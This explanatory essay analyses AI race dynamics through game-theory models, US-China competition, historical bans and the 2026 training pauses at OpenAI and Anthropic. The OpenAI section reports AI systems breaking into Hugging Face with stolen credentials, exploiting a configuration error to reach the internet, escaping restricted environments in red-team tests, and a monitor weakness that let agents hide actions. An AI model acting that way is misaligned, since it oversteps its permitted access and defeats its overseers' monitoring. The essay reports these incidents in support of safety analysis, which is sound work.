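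In the trust game, a developer whose rival holds back does best by holding back too, because it gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get by racing. But a developer that holds back alone still gets nothing. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 4*p* for holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, for racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Two developers who would both prefer to hold back may race because each thinks the other probably will.

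Inspections could be enough to prevent a race in the trust game. If they raise each developer's confidence in the other from 40 to 60 per cent, both should switch from racing to holding back, even though neither the technology nor their interests have changed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a developer gains by racing even when it knows for certain that its rival is holding back. Inspections help only if the rival can respond to what they reveal. Suppose the two play once a year, and a developer that breaks the agreement gets 4 in the first year and 1 in each later year, when both race. Over ten years it gets 13, but it would have got 30 if both had held back throughout. The threat of retaliation works best when nobody knows which year will be the last, because neither developer has a reason to hold back in a known final year. The threat fails if a one-year lead wins the contest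 for good.

The dispute is partly about whether winning alone is better than holding back together. A commentary for the Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the beliefs that make people want to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. AI powerful enough to give one country dominance, they argue, would also be powerful enough to escape that country's control or to frighten a rival into attacking. They therefore see the situation as a trust game, in which each side does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same.

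Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when one game turns into the other. In their model, each of two states either races towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) or pauses to make it safe. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. Winning safely scores 1, and losing to a safe winner scores 0 if the winner takes everything.

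For two evenly matched states in a fairly predictable contest, their formulas imply that racing is always better as long as a catastrophe scores above about −1.6. Between about −1.6 and −8.9, the states are in a trust game. Below about −8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If losing were less terrible, scoring 0.3 instead of 0, the trust game would begin at about −0.8.

Many people would put human extinction far below −1.6 on this scale, so holding back seems to be the better choice under the model. But this result depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk from racing. If racing gave the same head start with only a 1 per cent risk, the governments would be in a trust game only if a catastrophe scored about −38 or lower. Two governments could agree on how bad extinction would be and still play different games because they disagreed about how likely it was.

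A state that is behind is also harder to persuade to pause, because racing is its best hope of catching up. If the leader would have an 80 per cent chance of winning when both paused, the follower would join only if a catastrophe scored below about −3.1.

The model is more favorable to a moratorium than it appears. When both states pause, one still goes on to win safely, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban that leaves both without superintelligence. Two of the paper's seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Neither point makes the arithmetic wrong, but the paper shows only that a pause can be in a state's interest, not that it currently is.

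The states would also need a way to check on each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Inspectors could find a large data centre by its electricity use, but they could easily miss a better training method on a researcher's laptop. Rendall and colleagues expect such methods will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting chips might therefore stop working after some years.

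### How a race erodes safety

Developers can usually decide how careful to be, as well as whether to race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

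In the model, success is worth 1 to the winning team and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A parameter called enmity determines how much a team minds a rival's success, which is as good as the team's own when there is no enmity and as bad as a disaster when enmity is at its maximum.

When skill varies at random between 0 and 2, the largest possible gap in skill matters twice as much as abandoning all precautions. Under this assumption, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

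| | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams and more enmity between them both make a disaster more likely. The researchers were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' skill. Such a team weighs the extra chance of winning by cutting corners against the risk of ruining a victory it might have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut them to stay ahead.

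Inspections may still be a good idea. In the trust game, developers benefit from learning whether a rival is holding back, while the harm in this model comes from learning how good a rival is. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a company is following agreed precautions without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough. Public rankings of AI models, by contrast, show every company how far ahead its competitors are and usually very little about their safety work.

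The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that every team enters the race, and that a losing team never causes a disaster. Because the model also assumes that there is a race, it can't help anyone decide whether one exists.

### Is the United States in a race with China?

American politicians of both parties describe AI development as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying much the same. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts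 that the race will intensify.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, calls the story of a US-China race to AGI "the most dangerous fiction". In 2025, he and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China was not racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its leaders, who had not made it a national priority, wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. On this account, the race to AGI was between American companies.

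Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI. China's latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The article also reports that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national project to build AGI would probably require.

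Transformer also describes how American companies benefit from the story. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its proposals for the government's 2025 AI plan, and opponents of a California safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

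These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the Wire China article and the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues quote him in support of the same conclusion. A threat can also be real even if some people have an interest in exaggerating it. Official plans are weak evidence about anything a government wants to keep secret, but the absence of a national computing project is better evidence because huge data centres are difficult to hide.

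Chinese companies have shown interest in more than office software. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. This weakens Transformer's comparison between the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese developer Zhipu and the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI, since Zhipu is much smaller than Alibaba. Americans are still spending far more overall, but China has fewer advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, so its lower spending could reflect that shortage rather than a lack of interest.

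The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his administration has repeatedly loosened controls on chip sales to China and allowed Nvidia to export its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not fully adopted a racing strategy. Some officials have a different race in mind, won by the country whose chips and software the rest of the world uses.

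As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, which is the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. The two countries do compete over AI in trade, military strength and prestige. That competition could be enough to make both adopt AI widely, but it is a much weaker reason to think both must build superintelligence as fast as possible.

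The belief that countries are racing could cause them to race. In the trust game, an American official who hears every week that China is racing will lower their estimate of *p*, and so will a Chinese official who reads the American speeches. Once both estimates fall below one half, both governments have a reason to race, even if neither wanted to at the start.

Who is competing also matters. No authority stands above the United States and China, so they would have to agree on limits themselves, and the two governments have begun to discuss AI. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all subject to American law. If the fastest race is between them, one of Dafoe's conditions doesn't hold, because Congress could set the same limits for all three. Companies that cite China when they oppose such limits are in effect arguing that it would be too risky for Congress to use an authority it already has.

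### What competition leaves open

Even strong competition selects only for whatever helps a group compete, and several designs may do that about equally well. American, British and Canadian engineers developed three quite different kinds of nuclear reactor during the Cold War, and all three supplied electricity for decades. AI may allow similar variety. Transformer reports that some prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think general intelligence needs a body that can act in the physical world. Most American money has gone into ever larger language models. If both approaches work, competition between the countries won't have decided which one people end up with.

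Competition between countries does little to determine who owns a technology. The United States, Britain and France all faced the same Soviet threat, yet by 1950 private companies supplied most American homes with electricity, while Britain and France had nationalized their electricity industries. A country that must have powerful AI to keep up with its rivals could get it from private companies, a public utility or a state laboratory, and the profits would go to different people in each case.

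Competition can work for or against safety measures. An AI company whose agents keep deleting customers' files will lose business, so it has reason to fix that fault. It has much less reason to spend money preventing a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Airlines would be similarly tempted to skimp on maintenance, but regulators hold them all to the same standards, so an airline that follows the rules doesn't lose business to one that ignores them. Airlines still compete fiercely on fares and routes.

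When a society gives in to competition depends on how strong the pressure is and how long people are willing to resist it. Dafoe uses Britain's small local power stations as another example of a choice that competition ended. He says in the interview that they lasted until the Second World War, but Parliament set up a national grid in 1926, after the First World War had shown how badly the small stations served munitions factories. Britain gave in, as Dafoe's theory predicts, but it kept its local systems for decades after Chicago's suppliers merged, and the main cost was more expensive electricity.

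## Technologies that societies stopped, delayed or confined

Determinists expect every society to eventually stop resisting a technology that is useful enough, as Britain did with its national grid. The best test of this claim is other attempts to hold back a technology, whether they succeeded or failed.

### What counts as restraint

To call a case restraint, a historian has to show that a technology was feasible, that someone had a strong reason to develop it, and that it was stopped, delayed or confined because people decided to hold it back.

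Many popular examples do not show a society deciding to hold back a technology it could have used. A 1977 treaty against using the weather as a weapon has held, but nobody has found a reliable way to use it as one. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a delay that nobody decided on, in which English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

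The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter test. It collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. A government that abandons a weapon because it costs too much would not count.

A society can abandon a technology, delay it, confine it to certain uses, or limit who gets it. Some of these are much easier than others. The world has not abandoned nuclear weapons, for example, but governments have limited their spread fairly well.

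### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her horrified instructor contacted her supervisor, Paul Berg, and Mertz dropped the plan. By October 1973 another of Berg's students, working with two researchers from outside Berg's laboratory, had copied frog DNA in *E. coli*, showing that the technique worked.

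On 26 July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria drug resistance they did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium. It lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with precautions based on each experiment's risk.

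Scientists had good reasons to continue the research. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* predicted "significant practical utility", and some people had already seen the commercial possibilities. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, on behalf of two researchers who had signed Berg's letter. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in 1976. A university team in San Francisco later broke the new safety rules while racing to clone the insulin gene.

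Regulators relaxed the Asilomar restrictions on recombinant DNA research partly because tests suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria were unlikely to spread disease. A temporary precaution is supposed to end when the danger turns out to be small, so *Scientific slop* is too harsh when it calls Asilomar a failure in substance. The paper's reason is that competitive pressure led scientists to abandon most of the restrictions within a decade. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local rules on this research helped the biotechnology industry to operate around Boston.

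### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Most countries soon condemned or banned human cloning. Karpf recalls in *the myth of technological inevitability* that WIRED magazine spent the next five years telling readers that human cloning was the future and they should get used to it. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

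It is unclear whether bans prevented human cloning, because cloning is also difficult. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and the Chinese researchers who cloned monkeys in 2018 failed in most of their attempts. In *Differential Technology Development*, a survey of past bans, Sandberg thinks the ban on human cloning has worked simply because very few people want a clone.

Editing the genes of embryos is a harder test, because more parents might want it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Although nearly all other scientists accepted the rule against this, one was able to break it, and China later sent him to prison.

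### Blinding lasers and nuclear weapons

On 13 October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The weapons were feasible, since a Chinese manufacturer was already advertising one. According to the Red Cross, this was the first treaty since 1868 to ban a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. Sandberg reports that interest in such weapons has stayed low, although armies have developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which may partly get round the ban. Armies gave up little by accepting the ban, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy can usually shoot him instead.

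Nuclear weapons offer a much bigger advantage. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. That count overstates how much they gave up, because it includes programmes that were only considered, but South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

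*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 view that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for "perhaps half a decade". He was right about knowledge, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did. But a country also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either requires large, expensive plants. Governments could therefore restrict the materials long after the principles were public. Sandberg thinks that political pressure did more than law to keep countries from trying to build a bomb.

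Treaties work less well when cheating is easy to hide. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, and then secretly ran a very large germ weapons programme in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones.

### Airliners, power stations and crops

In March 1971 the US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner after protests about its noise and cost. This is a weaker example of restraint than it appears, because Boeing would not build the plane without public money. Concorde, its British and French rival, flew for only two airlines. The 1973 US ban on civilian supersonic flights over land is a stronger example. It had lasted more than fifty years when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in June 2025.

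Countries with similar technology have made very different decisions about nuclear power. After the oil crisis of 1973, the French government announced a huge building programme without a parliamentary debate, and France eventually got about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Austrians voted in 1978 not to switch on a plant that was already finished. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990.

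Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites an estimate that closing the first half of the country's reactors added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage, and 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year. The estimated benefits of reduced nuclear waste and accident risk were about $0.2 billion a year.

The United States never banned nuclear power, but companies finished none of the reactors they began building there between 1978 and 2013. AI Impacts blames safety rules that grew stricter, sometimes during construction, and reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. But demand for electricity also grew much more slowly after 1973, so utilities needed fewer plants of any kind. Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021) studied 79 countries and found that circumstances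 such as being close to a major supplier largely explain which ones adopted nuclear power. Many countries without reactors therefore probably never resisted them. These circumstances do not explain why Italy and Germany closed working reactors.

European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998. They started again in 2004, but since 2015 each EU country has been able to ban growing them, and more than half have done so. EU farmers grow one modified maize, mostly in Spain. But Europe imports millions of tonnes of modified soya every year to feed its animals, so its governments have restricted growing these crops much more than using them.

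### Bans that failed

In January 1535 Francis I of France banned printing after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass. He backed down within weeks. Catholic rulers had more success with licensing and censorship, which left the presses running but limited what they could print. Barnett and colleagues count these controls as a failure because Protestantism spread anyway. But it did less well in Spain and Italy, where censorship was strict, so the controls may have achieved some of what the rulers wanted.

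Britain restricted the export of textile machinery from 1774 to 1843 to keep an advantage over other countries, while continuing to use the machines itself. Smugglers took out parts and drawings, and skilled workers carried the designs in their heads. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and within two years had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Richard Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in England in 1771, so the United States was about twenty years behind.

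The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, starting long before the 1990s. In 1993 it also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decode private calls. It investigated the best-known developer of encryption software, Philip Zimmermann, for three years but never charged him. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how the munitions rules held back private cryptography until 1996. The rules failed when companies needed encryption to do business online and anyone could copy the software. This history contradicts Barnett and colleagues, who say that the government prosecuted developers and that its efforts collapsed within five years.

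The table compares the cases. The entries are rough, and several could reasonably be different.

| Case | Size and speed of advantage | Substitutes | Who could do it | Ease of detection | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, within years | Few | Many laboratories | Hard | 7 months, then rules |
| Human cloning | Small, slow | Other fertility treatment | Some laboratories | Hard before birth | Since 1997 |
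| Blinding lasers | Small, immediate | Ordinary weapons | Several armies | Easy once used | Since 1995 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Large, after years of work | Protection by an ally | Dozens of countries | Fairly easy | Since the 1960s, with breaches |
| US supersonic airliner | Small, slow | Ordinary jets | One or two companies | Very easy | Since 1971 |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Moderate, slow | Gas, coal, imports | State utility | Very easy | Since 1990 |
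| Modified crops in the EU | Moderate, within a season | Ordinary crops | A few seed companies | Fairly easy | Since 1998, with exceptions |
| Printing in France | Large, fast | Copying by hand | Many printers | Hard | Weeks for the full ban |
| British machinery | Large, within years | Hand spinning | Any trained mechanic | Hard | About 20 years |
| US encryption | Large, fast | Weaker encryption | Any programmer | Very hard | Decades, then a few years |

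None of the bans Sandberg examined was fully effective, but he concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, have strong reasons to want it, and answer to many different authorities.

### The substitutes objection

Barnett and colleagues explain these successes by arguing that societies can easily restrain a technology if a substitute works nearly as well, as coal and gas do in place of nuclear power, or if its benefits are slow, as they would be for cloning. They argue that people may delay or regulate a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages, but will not forgo it.

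In most of these cases, restrictions tended to last when the technology had a good substitute. Airlines could fly ordinary jets instead of supersonic ones, and European farmers could plant ordinary seeds instead of genetically modified ones. Printing, spinning machines and encryption had no good substitutes, and attempts to restrict them mostly failed. The pause in genetic engineering also fits this pattern, because it was only a delay.

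Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test, but their argument explains why the first nuclear powers kept their bombs, not why dozens of other countries never acquired any. West Germany and Japan could rely on a US promise to defend them instead of building their own. Neutral Sweden had no such promise, yet it gave up its plans for a bomb in the 1960s. Restraint has worked on most countries but not on the great powers. This limit is important for AI because the leading AI countries are the United States and China.

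The Covid vaccines are harder to reconcile with the claim about speed. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials might have made the vaccines available over a month earlier, which could have prevented many thousands of deaths and avoided economic losses in the billions or even trillions of dollars. Nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way. AI Impacts attributes this to medical ethics and to review boards that are blamed for approving a harmful trial but not for blocking a useful one.

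Determinists can answer that vaccine companies would not have received most of those benefits, and AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. But governments were losing huge amounts of money and had strong reason to hurry. Even so, they gave up only some time, because ordinary trials worked as a substitute.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that the argument is unfalsifiable, because determinists can always say that a technology people forgo was not decisive. They could avoid this by judging the substitutes beforehand and saying how good a substitute has to be. Coal replaced German reactors, but the switch cost billions of dollars and killed about a thousand people a year. If coal still counts as a good enough substitute, then a great many technologies have substitutes.

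People can also create substitutes on purpose. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which governments subsidized for years before it could compete. He says it provides close to half of the world's electricity. The true share is about a third, but the example still supports his point. The chemical company DuPont stopped researching replacements for CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, around 1980 and resumed in 1986, when international limits looked likely. The prospect of limits helped to produce the substitute, so the lack of a substitute today does not prove that a ban would fail.

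### Missing cases and bans that may still fail

Maas points out that people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the ones that nobody built. Few have heard, for example, of the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Many other projects probably ended in a meeting that left no public record, so historians may underestimate how common restraint is.

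It is easy to overestimate how often societies restrain technology, because anyone looking for restraint will find cancelled projects that would have failed anyway. Maas's list of restrained technologies includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were heavy, dangerous and hard to justify once missiles worked. It also includes the Tokugawa ban on firearms, which historians doubt. Such lists can't show how common restraint is, just as lists of multiple discoveries can't show how common those are.

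A long record of success is weaker evidence that a ban will last than it seems. If a ban has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, it has a 55 per cent chance of lasting thirty years but only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. The ban on blinding lasers could easily have this failure rate, and nobody could tell from its first thirty-one years.

Old restraints can also end quickly. Scientists avoided research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold, according to AI Impacts. In 2025, Belgium's parliament voted to repeal its 2003 law phasing out nuclear power.

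Other restraints get stronger over time. Companies that build few reactors don't learn to build them cheaply, so nuclear power stays expensive and fewer people want it. Even a ban that eventually fails can change a great deal. If it delays a dangerous technology by fifty years, two generations live without the technology and have time to prepare, even though determinists were right that it would exist.

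### Where AI fits

Frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, resembles nuclear weapons in needing large, expensive equipment that few suppliers can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases its plan for monitoring AI chips largely on how complex and centralized their manufacture is. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which governments would track new chips and move all large groups of them into monitored data centres.

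But a nuclear reactor is easier to recognize than a forbidden use of a data centre. AI Impacts notes that a company training a new AI and a company updating a search engine may look similar from outside. A finished model is also a file that people can copy, as they copied encryption software.

AI has the quick, widespread benefits that made printing and encryption hard to restrict. Maas adds that some earlier technologies were easier to give up because they took a long time to develop with nothing to sell along the way, or because a single institution controlled them. Several companies are developing AI, and they sell each new model while working on the next.

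AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because people who copy it already have a design and know it works. This suggests that governments would find it easier to hold back the next generation of AI than to withdraw the current one. Nuclear weapons were an exception, since nobody prevented their invention but governments did limit their spread. They could do so because a bomb design is useless without fissile material, whereas a copied AI model runs on chips that many companies already own.

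AI might also require a higher standard of restraint. Nine nuclear powers are much less dangerous than twenty-five, so an agreement that failed to stop every country was still worth having. AI Impacts warns that if a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough. Countries would also have to detect cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement between two AI powers lasts only while each could still respond to a secret advance by the other. A country that secretly restarts a bomb programme usually needs years to finish, but an AI developer with enough chips might need only months.

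## Whether developers and governments can slow AI down

During 2026, OpenAI twice interrupted some of its training of more capable AI, and Anthropic put off starting its next large model. No government ordered either pause, and neither company had a rival's promise to do the same, so the pauses are a fair test of what one developer can achieve alone.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. OpenAI temporarily stopped running its best models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet.

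On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework, a set of rules OpenAI wrote for itself, then required the company to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were ready. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs and evaluations continued.

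OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

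During this pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns. By November customers could use a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

A company under heavy competitive pressure can therefore stop training its best models when its managers decide to, and its employees can influence that decision, but the same managers decide when to start again. Two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

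The pauses probably changed how OpenAI trains its models more than when the models arrive. In August the company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. By November frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. These changes outlasted the pauses and will continue to cost the company money.

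### Anthropic's six weeks

In September, while OpenAI was still dealing with its summer incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, joint regulation of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China on safety while export controls stayed in place.

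Amodei added that progress would "still seem fast", and he was probably right. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that rate, the company could halve its pace and still improve its models about as fast as it did in 2025.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he promised to extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

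UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. Anthropic did move dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than a hundred others are due to follow. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

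Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training begins. But in its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something.

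It is less clear that the delay hurt Anthropic much. The company released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But a major index was adding the company that day and index funds had to buy, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the pause. An earlier decision may have hurt Anthropic more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

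Amodei still calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", which are separate claims. If Anthropic keeps going because Amodei thinks stopping would be bad, that is not evidence that it couldn't stop. He writes that the company would stop if he ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic could stop its own development, though stopping the whole industry may be infeasible because no company can give orders to the others.

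### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effect of Anthropic's measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because researchers keep looking for better methods with the models they already have while the big training run waits. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever they have found. The main loss is the help the new model would have given them. Suppose it would let them work 6 per cent faster than the current model does. If it arrives 42 days late, they lose 6 per cent of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. If Anthropic had stopped all its research, it would have lost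 the full 42 days. The next model might still come out weeks late, since the estimate is about dangerous capabilities, not the release date.

A waiting period delays progress more because it applies again to every new model. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such a rule would delay superintelligence. Its figures are in the last column of the table, and Lifland's are in the other two.

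| Wait before using each new model for research | AI that can do all AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The two sets of estimates agree partly because they come from the same model, and Lifland stresses that his estimates are medians of wide distributions. He also assumes, generously, that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. If new AI systems help less with research than was assumed in the model, keeping them from researchers will delay progress less.

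Even so, these delays are far shorter than Amodei hopes for. He argued in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) criticizes the 14-day wait more harshly. Häggström makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, and calculates that the waits would then total only twelve weeks. He wants the companies to stop rather than move slightly more slowly towards a danger they can't see.

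### Whether rivals would catch up

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic would give up between a tenth and a quarter of its lead over China. But if Lifland is right that continued research makes up for most of the six weeks, Anthropic would lose very little of its technical lead. Critics therefore can't easily argue both that the pause is too small to make anyone safer and that it greatly helps competitors. Anthropic could still lose some sales if its next model reaches customers late.

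A longer pause would put more of the American lead at risk, though perhaps less than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely. If American companies limited their computing power or their use of AI in research, ChinaTalk expects them to lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. If American companies kept developing new models but released them six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change.

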